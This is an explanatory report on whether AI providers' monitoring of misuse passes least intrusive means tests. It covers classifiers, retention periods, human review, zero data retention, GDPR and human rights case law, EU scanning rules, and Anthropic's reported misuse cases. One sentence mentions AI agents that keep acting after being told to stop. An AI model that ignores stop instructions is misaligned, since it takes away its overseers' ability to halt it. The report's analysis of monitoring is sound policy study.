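# Least intrusive means tests for AI providers' monitoring of misuse

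## How AI providers monitor use, and what the test asks

Companies that run AI models check what people do with them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use software to search users' conversations for cyberattacks, weapons work, planned violence and other uses that their rules forbid. Sometimes an employee then reads the conversation. In this report, a provider is a company that runs a model and receives users' prompts, and monitoring is any examination, by machine or by people, of prompts, model outputs or usage records to find misuse.

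A least intrusive means test is a way to decide how much monitoring a provider can justify. The idea comes from public law. German administrative courts developed it in the late nineteenth century to limit police discretion, and it is now used throughout European human rights and data protection law. Applied to a provider, the test is whether it could get the same protection while seeing, keeping or passing on less of what its users write.

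### One conversation, from prompt to police report

Suppose someone with an ordinary consumer account spends a week asking a chatbot for help getting into a company's network. This person may be a security tester the company hired or a thief, and the first message doesn't show which.

That message goes through a classifier, a program that scores a prompt, an output or a set of them for a type of harm. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), its classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained for the job, and several can run on the same conversation at once. Uploaded images get a simpler check, in which software computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes much the same tools, along with blocklists and reasoning models.

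Usually the score is low and the user gets an answer. When the score is high, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply. In ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response, and rarely bans anyone at this stage. The model may also refuse because it was trained to. Such a refusal involves no monitoring, so it belongs on any list of less intrusive alternatives.

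A flag is a classifier's signal that something may be misuse, and a flag on harmless use is a false positive. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations involve real misuse. The base rate (the share of all conversations that involve real misuse) is then one in 10,000. If the classifier flags 1,080 conversations and 80 of them are real misuse, its recall (the share of real misuse that it flags) is 80%. Its precision (the share of flags that are real misuse) is only about 7%, because the other 1,000 flags are false positives. Most of its flags are therefore wrong, even though it flags only about one in a thousand harmless conversations.

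Meanwhile, the provider stores the week's messages. On a consumer account it would store most of them anyway, since users want a chat history, so monitoring adds a further use of the data and sometimes a longer retention window, the time before the provider deletes it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the periods for consumer accounts. When a user deletes a chat, the company removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. If its automated systems have flagged the chat as a violation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

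Storing interactions lets providers analyse them together later. A week of questions about the network may look like a plan even if each question looks like homework on its own. To detect harmful cyber use, Anthropic uses software to summarise individual interactions and then analyse the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. Its staff also compare the account's activity with typical usage and with outside data on known attackers. Investigations can also begin without a classifier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources among its sources of leads, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* includes reports from users.

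The next step is human review, in which a person working for the provider or its contractor reads the conversation. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for further review. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. He found that all five providers reserve the right to have people read consumer chats, but only Gemini warns users of this in the interface. Because he relied on the public record, his study doesn't show how often anyone actually reads them.

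If the reviewer decides that the user is a thief, OpenAI will probably ban them. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It handles child sexual abuse material separately, banning the account and reporting apparent material to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports.

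### Which steps apply to which customers

The sequence above describes consumer accounts. Businesses often use a model under different terms, through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model. By default, OpenAI keeps API "abuse monitoring logs", which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to prevent harm.

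Some business customers obtain zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering a request, apart from stated exceptions. Classifiers still run on each request under ZDR, but the provider loses analysis across requests and human review, because both need a stored copy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states one exception. The company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

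In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both looked for something between ZDR and ordinary storage. Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even from ZDR customers, as set out in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Many regulated businesses found this hard to accept. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative that uses customer-held logs, which are conversation records kept in storage that the business customer controls and the provider's software may scan. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that flags go to the customer's own staff, and that customers who do not want Anthropic's employees to review their content can opt in to fully automated review. OpenAI previewed a similar design in August, Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI receives only a narrow signal about the type of activity.

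| Step | Consumer account | Business account, default terms | ZDR | Customer-held logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes, one request at a time | Yes |
| Storage | By the provider | By the provider, up to 30 days on OpenAI's API | None, apart from exceptions | By the customer |
| Later analysis across conversations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by software |
| Human review by the provider | Possible after a flag or report | Possible after a flag | Only under an exception | At OpenAI, only under an exception; at Anthropic, none required if the customer opts in to fully automated review |
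| Ban | Yes | Yes | Possible, on the classifier's signal | Possible at OpenAI, on a limited signal |
| Police report based on content | Possible | Possible | Little for the provider to report from | Mostly depends on what the customer shares |

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, and some features of its API store data even when ZDR is on. Anyone checking a provider's claim of zero retention therefore needs to know which model, feature and customer it covers.

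Two technical arrangements could also keep content from the provider. Confidential computing processes data in protected hardware that is meant to keep it from the machine's operator. On-device screening runs the classifier on the user's own phone or computer.

### The four parts of the test

The least intrusive means question belongs to a longer legal test, the proportionality test, which has four parts: legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance. Shop cameras are a good example because the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has already covered them in the consultation draft of its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019). A final version followed in January 2020.

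Imagine a shopkeeper who keeps losing stock and is choosing between a guard, a camera and searches of customers' bags.

- **Legitimate aim.** The shopkeeper has to say what the measure is for. "Safety" alone is too vague for the EDPB, and the problem has to be real and present. A record of past thefts would show that, as would figures for the neighbourhood, but national crime statistics would not.
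- **Suitability.** The measure has to be capable of helping. A camera pointed at the till does nothing about shelves by the door.
- **Necessity.** This part asks whether a less intrusive means would serve the aim. The EDPB mentions guards, better lighting and security locks, and considers that such measures can work as well as cameras against burglary, theft and vandalism. If they would work here, the camera fails.
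- **Balance.** Even a measure with no gentler substitute can cost too much. Searching every bag might be the only way to stop people pocketing chocolate bars, and it would still be out of proportion to the loss.

The aim of monitoring also limits later uses of the data. In a summary of the video guidelines, the EDPB (2026) warns against using security cameras for unexpected purposes such as marketing or employee monitoring. An AI provider would do something similar if it used its safety logs as training data.

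English courts use nearly the same four questions when they review the state's interference with human rights. In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) studied how British security and police practitioners apply them to automated analysis, and found confusion over the word "necessity". Some interviewees used it to ask whether there is a pressing social need, which is a question about the aim, while others used it to ask whether a less intrusive means exists. The confusion matters for providers too, because a company that calls its monitoring necessary on the grounds that cyberattacks are serious has established an aim but has not yet compared its method with any alternative.

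The main appeal of the necessity question is that it requires this comparison. Janjeva and colleagues report the argument that asking it protects rights better than balancing does, because decision-makers must consider alternatives. But they also cite an experiment in which legal experts' prior policy preferences appeared to affect what they found proportionate, and a warning from scholars of EU counterterrorism law that assessments written before a measure takes effect may be shaped to confirm the assumptions behind it. A provider that assesses its own monitoring is exposed to both problems, and it usually also chooses which alternatives to consider.

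### What "less intrusive" can mean

The shopkeeper's three options are hard to rank by intrusiveness. A camera records everyone who comes in, though perhaps nobody watches the footage before the system deletes it. A bag search affects only customers with bags and leaves no record, but a stranger sees their medicines and letters. A guard sees only what is on open display, yet may follow someone around the shop on a hunch. The EDPB says that watching live can be more intrusive than recording and automatically deleting the footage after a limited time.

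The reason is that intrusion has several dimensions, and five of them matter most for AI providers.

Automated monitoring looks worst when judged by how many people it covers. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* makes this point about state investigations, which AI could extend to far more people than was possible before. People disagree about whether the number should count. In a case about live facial recognition, the English Court of Appeal held that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because many others are affected too. Critics answer that scanning a crowd places a whole population under surveillance, and that looking at one person at a time will always miss this. Janjeva and colleagues treat the question as open. Whichever side it takes, a provider that scans everyone's messages should at least report how many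 people that covers.

How much a message reveals about a person depends on the medium as well as the topic. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, points out that chats may disclose far more context about a person than a form or a search query, because the back-and-forth encourages people to say more and because they upload documents, images and voice recordings. A classifier that processes a single message has access to less of this context than one that processes a month of messages.

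Providers' privacy promises rely most on who or what sees the content. The facial recognition judgment gives them some support. As Janjeva and colleagues read it, the court considered that the system materially intruded on a person's privacy only if it flagged a possible match and an officer then reviewed it. But that system compared faces with a watchlist, and software that interprets a conversation about someone's marriage extracts much more information.

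How long the intrusion lasts depends on how long the provider keeps both the text and what it derives from the text. These periods can differ. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for two years and their classifier scores for seven.

The last dimension is the consequences for the user, which can range from a warning to a lost account to a police visit. Janjeva and colleagues argue that judging an automated method requires considering the action it may lead to, including action by other organisations.

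Sometimes one option is less intrusive on every dimension. If a provider can delete logs after 30 days instead of 90 without changing detection or anything else, the shorter period is less intrusive on any measure. Often, though, an option is less intrusive on one dimension and more intrusive on another, as with two settings OpenAI offers business customers. Under Safety Retention, the company may keep content that classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. Under Private Retention, it may keep flagged content and also a sample of other requests, all encrypted, and it excludes the material from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Safety Retention stores fewer people's words but exposes more people's words to human readers, so which setting is less intrusive depends on whether storage or human review counts for more.

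Human review raises the same difficulty more sharply, because removing it can make the consequences for users worse. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers remain useful as automated review improves, because they can tell real misuse from false alarms. In the invented example above, a provider that banned users on flags alone would close the accounts of 1,000 innocent people to catch 80 who had misused the service. If someone read all 1,080 conversations before any bans, those 1,000 people would have their conversations read, but most would keep their accounts.

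No formula settles such trade-offs, and Janjeva and colleagues note that the proportionality test does not require one, because an assessor can weigh rights and interests roughly. But the assessor does have to state the measure before comparing the options. A workable measure might rank human reading and wrongful bans first, then the length of storage, then the number of people whose messages only a machine has scanned. Someone else could defend a different order, but writing the order down lets both of them see where they disagree.

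## What the law requires of a less intrusive alternative

Where a provider's users live largely determines whether the law requires it to run this test. European and Canadian privacy law applies a version of the test to private companies. American law applies its strictest version only to governments, and the US Supreme Court has declined to require even governments to use the least intrusive search. Legal systems also differ on how good an alternative must be before it counts against the method in use.

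| Rule | Does it bind an AI provider? | What the alternative has to match |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights convention, Article 8 | Indirectly, through national courts | No fixed standard |
| GDPR, legitimate interests | Yes | Just as effective, within reason |
| GDPR, data minimisation | Yes | Enough for the purpose, with less data |
| EU Regulation 2026/1881 | Probably only if it also runs a messaging service | The state of the art in the industry |
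| Canadian privacy law | Yes | Comparable cost and benefit |
| US strict scrutiny | No, governments only | At least as effective |
| US Fourth Amendment | No, governments only | No duty to use the least intrusive search |

### Human rights law and workplace messages

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. The Convention binds states, so a user cannot take an AI provider to the European Court of Human Rights, but can complain there that the national courts failed to protect them from a company. The Court's leading judgment on workplace monitoring, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), arose from such a complaint.

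Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company recorded his messages for about a week in 2007 and found that he had also been writing to his brother and his fiancée, partly about his health and sex life. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. According to the Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee's electronic communications*, the Strasbourg court found a violation because the Romanian courts had not struck a fair balance between the interests at stake.

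The judgment lists what national courts should examine in such cases: advance notice, the extent of the monitoring, its justification, less intrusive mechanisms, the consequences for the employee, and safeguards (Woods, 2017). On less intrusive mechanisms, the Court asked whether the employer could have achieved its aim without directly reading the full content of the messages. It also distinguished the flow of communications, such as who wrote to whom and when, from their content.

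For an AI provider, flow would mean usage records, such as the number and timing of requests. These might show that someone is running thousands of automated queries, but they would rarely distinguish a request for malware from a request for help with homework, so a provider can often explain why flow alone is not enough. The main lesson of the judgment, decided by eleven votes to six, is that someone has to give that explanation. According to Strasbourg Observers (2017), an academic blog on the Court, the Romanian courts had neither identified the specific aim of such strict monitoring nor examined less intrusive measures.

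### The GDPR: "less" or "least" intrusive

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds providers directly. A company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and the usual candidate for misuse monitoring is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). The EU's Court of Justice explained the three conditions for this basis in *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a dispute about Meta combining Facebook data with data from other sites and apps. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the users' interests must not take precedence.

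Processing is necessary only if the provider could not reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by means that restrict users' rights less. The EDPB's Guidelines 1/2024, issued for consultation in October 2024, contain the same test. The word "reasonably" presumably excludes alternatives that exist only as research prototypes, but neither the test nor the Guidelines give a provider a general right to keep whatever system it has already built.

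A provider cannot avoid the question of less intrusive alternatives by changing its legal basis, because every basis in Article 6 of the GDPR except consent requires the processing to be necessary. Even with consent, data minimisation under Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose.

The provisions on legitimate interests and data minimisation may set different standards. *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025), by Anja Dekhuijzen and Paul De Hert, discusses whether necessity is about less or least intrusive means. Their research group, LSTS, states in a notice titled *New publication by Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen* that the standard is "less" for legitimate interests, according to the Court of Justice, and "least" for data minimisation.

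The "less intrusive" and "least intrusive" tests are logically closer than they sound. If no equally effective method is less intrusive than the one in use, that method is already the least intrusive of the equally effective ones. The practical difference is more likely to be in how hard the provider has to look for alternatives. Under a "less intrusive" test, it could compare its system with the leading alternatives, while a "least intrusive" test would also require it to justify each item of data within its chosen system. For example, it would have to explain why it stores a whole conversation when the flagged exchange and a few messages around it might be enough.

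*Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* also restricts the aims a provider can rely on. Meta had listed sharing information with law enforcement to prevent, detect and prosecute crime as one of its interests. The Court held that this cannot in principle be a private company's own legitimate interest because it is unrelated to the company's business, although a legal obligation could justify the processing. Keeping a network secure can qualify if the processing is necessary for it. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company may also have a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes in individual cases. A provider therefore has a stronger legal case for monitoring to protect its own service and users, and occasionally reporting what it finds, than for collecting conversations in case the police want them.

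### Scanning private messages for child abuse material

The EU's most explicit rule of this kind covers messages between people. The ePrivacy Directive makes these messages confidential, and since December 2020 it has applied to webmail and messaging apps. Several companies were already voluntarily scanning these services for child sexual abuse material. To let them continue, the EU adopted Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary exception for companies that use the least privacy-intrusive technology.

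That regulation is no longer in force. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that Parliament voted 311 to 228 against the proposed extension in March 2026. The exception lapsed after 3 April. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*. In July the EU restored the exception as Regulation 2026/1881, which applies until 3 April 2028. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* (2026) notes that Parliament's amendments excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from its scope.

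A chatbot that answers a single user probably falls outside the regulation, because the services it covers are those that carry messages between people. It is still the best available model of a least intrusive means rule for private monitoring. The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), includes these conditions:

- The technology must be in line with the state of the art in the industry and be the least privacy-intrusive.
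- Software that scans text may detect patterns that point to abuse, but must not be able to deduce the substance of what people write.
- A person must confirm previously unknown material, or suspected grooming, before the company reports it.
- The company may keep the data on a suspected case for at most 12 months.
- It must publish its error figures every year.

Some AI providers' current practice would not meet these conditions. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged chats is twice as long as the conditions allow. To tell an attacker from a security tester, a classifier built on a language model also has to work out what the user means, which is hard to reconcile with the condition on substance.

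According to the preamble in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), voluntary scanning, whatever its aim, interferes with the privacy of all users of the service, including those it does not flag. The English facial recognition ruling took a narrower view of what counts as a material intrusion, so a provider with users in both the EU and England should not assume that it can disregard unflagged conversations when assessing intrusion.

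The published error figures come from the earlier regulation. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers five companies in 2023 and 2024.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flags from hash-matching that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items acted on |
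| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags for new material and grooming on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed, out of those appealed |
| Microsoft | None | None | The company said it had too little data |

The percentages are not comparable. Google's and Yubo's show how often a flag was wrong. Meta's counts only mistakes that a user appealed successfully, so it leaves out wrongly flagged users who did not appeal. The Commission also cites a false positive rate as low as one in 50 billion for some tools. A rate that low is presumably a share of all items scanned, while Google's is a share of only the items flagged. Microsoft alone reported scanning 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024.

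The gap between Google and Yubo probably reflects their different tasks more than the quality of their software. Google was matching files against known images. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, was looking for new images and for adults grooming children, which requires interpretation. Detecting most misuse of AI models also requires interpretation, so AI providers' results are more likely to resemble Yubo's.

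None of these numbers shows whether a company chose the least intrusive technology. To judge that, the Commission needed to know what the alternatives detected and what they exposed, but the companies sent it no information on whether they had deployed their tools in the least privacy-intrusive way. The Commission concluded that the data could not settle whether the regulation was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it was disproportionate. In his *Chat control evaluation report*, the privacy campaigner and former MEP Patrick Breyer objects to this reasoning as an argument from ignorance. He has a point, because a lack of evidence of disproportion means little when the companies have not supplied the evidence that would reveal it. The regulation was weak in practice because companies could rely on the exception without showing that they had met the least-intrusive condition.

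Negotiators are now arguing over permanent rules, with a meeting due on 8 December 2026. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a community news report based largely on leaked documents, Parliament wants scanning limited to known material and specific users, with approval in advance. At least nine governments want to let companies look for new material and grooming as well. Searching only suspects' messages is far less intrusive than scanning everyone's, but it cannot find an offender whom nobody suspects. The two sides therefore disagree about how much detection a less intrusive alternative may give up.

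### Canada's "comparable cost and benefit"

Canada's federal privacy law for private companies, PIPEDA, lets an organisation collect, use or disclose personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. In applying this rule, courts and the Privacy Commissioner consider whether less invasive means would achieve the same ends at comparable cost and with comparable benefits.

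"Comparable" is looser than "equal", so a provider could not reject an alternative just because it detects slightly less misuse or costs slightly more. The provider can still openly cite cost as a reason. In *Eastmond v. Canadian Pacific Railway* (2004), a railway had put cameras in a Toronto yard after thefts and vandalism, and an employee complained. The Federal Court accepted the cameras, partly because the company had considered alternatives such as fencing and extra guards and found them too expensive or disruptive, and partly because managers looked at the recordings only after someone reported an incident.

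An AI provider could make a similar case for storing conversations that nobody reads unless they are flagged. But it would need to have worked out what the alternatives would cost, and conversations reveal much more than footage of people crossing a rail yard.

### The United States

American courts apply a least restrictive means test mainly to laws that limit speech. If a government restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, and the government must show that no less restrictive means would serve its purpose as well. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court kept a law on sexual material online from taking effect because the government had not shown that the law would work better than filtering software, which parents could install and which would restrict less speech.

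This test would matter if Congress ordered providers to block certain conversations, but it doesn't bind a provider that chooses to block them. A rule in India also binds only the authorities. They may order a large messaging service to identify who first sent a message, unless less intrusive means would work.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable government searches. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California police department had given its officers pagers with a monthly character limit, which Sergeant Jeff Quon kept exceeding. To find out whether the limit was too low for the work, his chief had two months of messages reviewed. Many were private, and some were sexually explicit. An appeals court ruled the search unreasonable because the department could have warned Quon in advance or let him black out his private messages before anyone read them.

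The Supreme Court reversed that decision, saying it had repeatedly refused to hold that only the least intrusive practicable search is reasonable, because judges looking back at a search can almost always think of some alternative. The Court still considered how intrusive the search was, noting that the department had requested only two months of transcripts and had removed the messages Quon sent off duty. Under *Quon*, then, a search must not be excessive, but the searcher doesn't have to prove that it chose the least intrusive option.

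Even this weaker limit doesn't normally apply to an AI provider, because of the private search doctrine. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that the Fourth Amendment protects people against searches by the government but not against private searches, unless the government has encouraged or taken part in a private search enough to make it the government's own. US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material but not to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court held that a company's scanning therefore remains a private search, since companies are "free to choose not to search their users' data".

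Under this doctrine, police who repeat a private search may not go further than the company did. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening the files. An investigator then opened them without a warrant, and the same appeals court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment. Other appeals courts have ruled differently on similar facts. Where *Wilson* applies, a company has a reason to have an employee look at the content before reporting it, so a rule that protects users from the police can lead to more human reading inside the company.

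A provider must also comply with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts access to users' communications. De Mello Barreto lists exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business, protecting the provider's own rights and property, and emergency disclosures. Providers generally seek consent through their privacy policies, though he notes that people often question whether this is legally sufficient. A chatbot company may also argue that it is the intended recipient of the message, unlike a phone company that carries other people's calls. None of these exceptions clearly requires a company to compare its monitoring with a less intrusive method.

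California comes closer to a least intrusive means test. Regulations under its consumer privacy law require a business's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and one factor is the minimum information needed for the purpose. Elsewhere in the country, a provider's own promises may constrain it more than privacy law does, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about how they use data.

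If the government made monitoring compulsory, courts could treat a provider's search as the government's. De Mello Barreto compares such a mandate with the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to keep records of customers' transactions. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because it covered specific categories of transactions and gave the government no direct access without legal process. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court protected location records held by a phone company, and lower courts now consider how revealing data is, how broad it is and whether people can avoid producing it. De Mello Barreto thinks AI conversations are highly revealing, but that avoidability is, for now, the weakest of the three grounds for protecting them, since people choose to type their questions.

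His suggested safeguards would make a mandate less intrusive. Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, providers could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and they would have to delete what they collected after a set period. Under current law, an American provider that monitors voluntarily has no general federal duty to adopt any of these safeguards.

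### Must the alternative work equally well?

Suppose a provider stores every conversation for a month to look for patterns across them. It could instead store only the conversations a classifier flags. It would then miss some attackers whose messages all look harmless individually, but it would keep far fewer people's conversations. Whether storing everything is "necessary" depends on which of two readings of the word one accepts.

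On the strict reading, more intrusive monitoring is necessary if the alternative catches less misuse. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, traces this reading to Germany's Constitutional Court, for which a measure fails only if another would have been equally effective and less harmful to rights. The legal theorist Robert Alexy defends it by treating rights as principles that people should realise as far as possible alongside competing aims. If a milder measure fully achieves the aim, the harsher one sacrifices part of a right for nothing. If the harsher measure achieves even a little more, whether that gain justifies the sacrifice is a question for the balancing stage. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, takes the strictest view and does not count an alternative as equal if it costs more.

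Bilchitz argues that this standard is too strong in some cases and too weak in others. It is too strong because a determined judge can nearly always find a slightly milder alternative, which was also the Supreme Court's worry in *Quon*. For example, a public education campaign paid for by tobacco companies might work just as well as health warnings on cigarette packets and interfere less with the companies' packaging, yet few people would conclude that the warnings are unlawful. The standard becomes too weak when courts, to avoid such results, accept weaker evidence or defer to the legislature while still claiming to apply a strict test. A provider would do the same if it adopted a strict standard and then took its own safety team's word that nothing else works.

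The standard is too weak because "equally effective" can exclude every realistic alternative. Germany once banned certain puffed-rice sweets that shoppers might mistake for chocolate. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban because a label would protect shoppers equally well. Labels would not literally protect shoppers equally well, since some people don't read them and a ban prevents every mistaken purchase. The court reached a sensible result by relaxing its test without saying so.

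Israel's Supreme Court kept the requirement that a less intrusive alternative be equally effective in the *Beit Sourik* case (2004), about the route of the separation barrier in the West Bank. Palestinian villagers proposed routes that would do them less harm. The court accepted the army's view that these gave Israelis less security, so the army's route passed the necessity test. The army's route then failed at the balancing stage because the harm to the villagers was out of proportion.

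Bilchitz proposes a moderate test with four steps:

1. Identify all feasible alternatives, and state what counts as feasible.
2. Keep those that achieve the aim in a "real and substantial" manner, a standard he takes from Canada's Supreme Court.
3. Estimate how much each one affects people's rights.
4. Compare them on both counts, and decide whether the chosen measure is the best of them.

Under this test, storing only flagged conversations remains an alternative to consider as long as it still catches a substantial share of serious misuse. It may be the preferred option if the gain in privacy outweighs the lost detection.

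Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German Constitutional Court, objects to putting this kind of weighing into the necessity stage. He thinks judges who do so deceive themselves, because they make value judgments at a stage that sounds factual. He would keep the stages apart so that everyone can see where the weighing happens. Bilchitz replies that the necessity stage involves value judgments anyway, since someone has to decide which alternatives are feasible and how much each one limits a right. He also thinks the two kinds of weighing differ, because only the necessity stage compares one measure with another.

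The Strasbourg court has not settled on either reading. Strasbourg Observers (2015) describes an article by Eva Brems and Laurens Lavrysen as a study of the Court's growing practice of putting less restrictive means at the centre of its reasoning. Lavrysen (2018), in *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers*, says that the Court has used such reasoning only occasionally. In 2012 its Grand Chamber stated, in a case about a Swiss religious movement's posters, that a measure is proportionate only if no other means would achieve the same end with less interference. A year later, in a case about political advertising on British television, it said that the central question was not whether less restrictive rules were possible.

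More often, the Court treats a milder option as one factor in the overall balance, as Strasbourg Observers (2013) explains, so an alternative can count even if it is slightly less effective. The same is true of legitimate interests under the GDPR. A weaker alternative may fail the "just as effectively" test at the necessity stage, but a provider that stores everything must still justify the extra intrusion when its interests are weighed against its users'. *Beit Sourik* suggests that the two readings will often lead to the same result.

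The choice between the strict and moderate readings matters more when a provider assesses itself. The provider picks the measure of effectiveness and holds most of the data, so under the strict reading it can nearly always find some respect in which its existing system does better, and reject the milder option on that basis alone. Under the moderate reading, it must state how much detection it would lose by using the milder option, and for which kinds of misuse. It may still be justified in rejecting that option. A small loss that is tolerable for spam may be intolerable for help with a biological weapon, so an assessor has to decide what counts as "real and substantial" separately for each harm.

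When evidence is disputed, Bilchitz rejects a general presumption in favour of the government, but would give each side's evidence more weight on the matters it knows best. A provider's evidence therefore deserves weight on what its classifiers miss, and much less on how it feels to have a stranger read a conversation about one's illness. Claiming that an alternative is unavailable is also not enough to justify a measure. South Africa's government defended the whipping of young offenders partly by arguing that it lacked the resources for other sentences, but the Constitutional Court examined that claim and struck the punishment down. Similarly, a provider that has never built a less intrusive system should have to show that it could not reasonably build one.

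## Naming the misuse and asking whether monitoring is needed

A provider that monitors for "safety" can justify reading anything, because any conversation might reveal a danger. A usable aim specifies the harm, who would suffer it and what the provider would do on finding it. For example, if the aim is to "find stolen customer accounts that thieves are using to break into companies, and close them within hours", an assessor can check whether monitoring achieves it and whether something less intrusive would.

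Providers' stated aims for monitoring vary in scope. In customer-held logs, Anthropic looks for work on cyberattacks or dangerous biology, and for compromised login details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, including fraud, influence operations and illicit distillation, in which other AI companies secretly train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's objection to distillation is partly commercial, but it also says that its safeguards do not carry over to the copies. OpenAI also wants to detect AI agents that keep acting after being told to stop. That is a fault in the model, and OpenAI might be able to detect it from records of the agent's actions without reading much of what the user wrote.

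Stating the aim of monitoring can reveal that the evidence doesn't match it. Two of Anthropic's biology cases concern researchers who used Claude to study venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes such as new painkillers. Anthropic was worried because the work had state support and could also have produced toxic agents. But it does not assert that the researchers intended harm, and it banned their accounts for using Claude from regions it does not serve. Account and network data might have been enough if the aim was to enforce regional limits, but if it was to prevent biological weapons, Anthropic would need to explain why these projects posed that risk. Broad searches also find mostly harmless work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

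The problem must also be real and present, as the EDPB requires of shopkeepers who want to install cameras. Hacking clearly meets this requirement, since Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure includes only the accounts Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how common such misuse is or how many accounts Anthropic missed.

### Where the misuse becomes visible

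How much a provider needs to see depends on whether the misuse is visible in one exchange (a prompt and its answer), across one user's sessions, or only across several accounts. The cases below come from Anthropic's 2026 report on activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones, and it was defending its new storage requirement in the summer of 2026. Anthropic seldom says which message revealed the misuse, so judging what a single exchange would have shown often takes some inference.

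| Case | What Anthropic saw | Would one exchange have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Virus research | In May 2026, a request for help with a grant application for work on how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity | Yes; a classifier blocked it |
| Espionage | A Russian-speaking operator's largely automated campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Probably some of the break-ins, but not the whole campaign |
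| Data extortion | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group stealing companies' data and demanding payment | Probably some of the thefts |
| Stolen credentials | In spring 2026, an activist attacking European political organisations for a month with other customers' API keys, which work like passwords for software | Probably the attacks, but not that the keys were stolen |
| Dating fraud | Over two weeks in April 2026, about 2.4 million messages from AI personas posing as real people | Rarely |
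| Sanctions evasion | A procurement manager in Moscow looking for suppliers of goods with military uses | Not the requests for quotes, but probably the manager's own briefings |
| Missile software | A group in Yemen writing guidance software for rockets and missiles | Only in part, because the group spread the work over many sessions |

A provider has the least reason to store anything when misuse is visible in a single exchange, because a classifier can act on it immediately. In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked all the related exchanges. Anthropic investigated further because a military institute was to do the research. It took this wider search to find a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where it is not available.

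The sanctions case is less clear. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". That is true of a request for a quote, but the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. A classifier checking one exchange at a time might have caught it. An assessor should look for such explicit statements before accepting that only a long record would have revealed the misuse.

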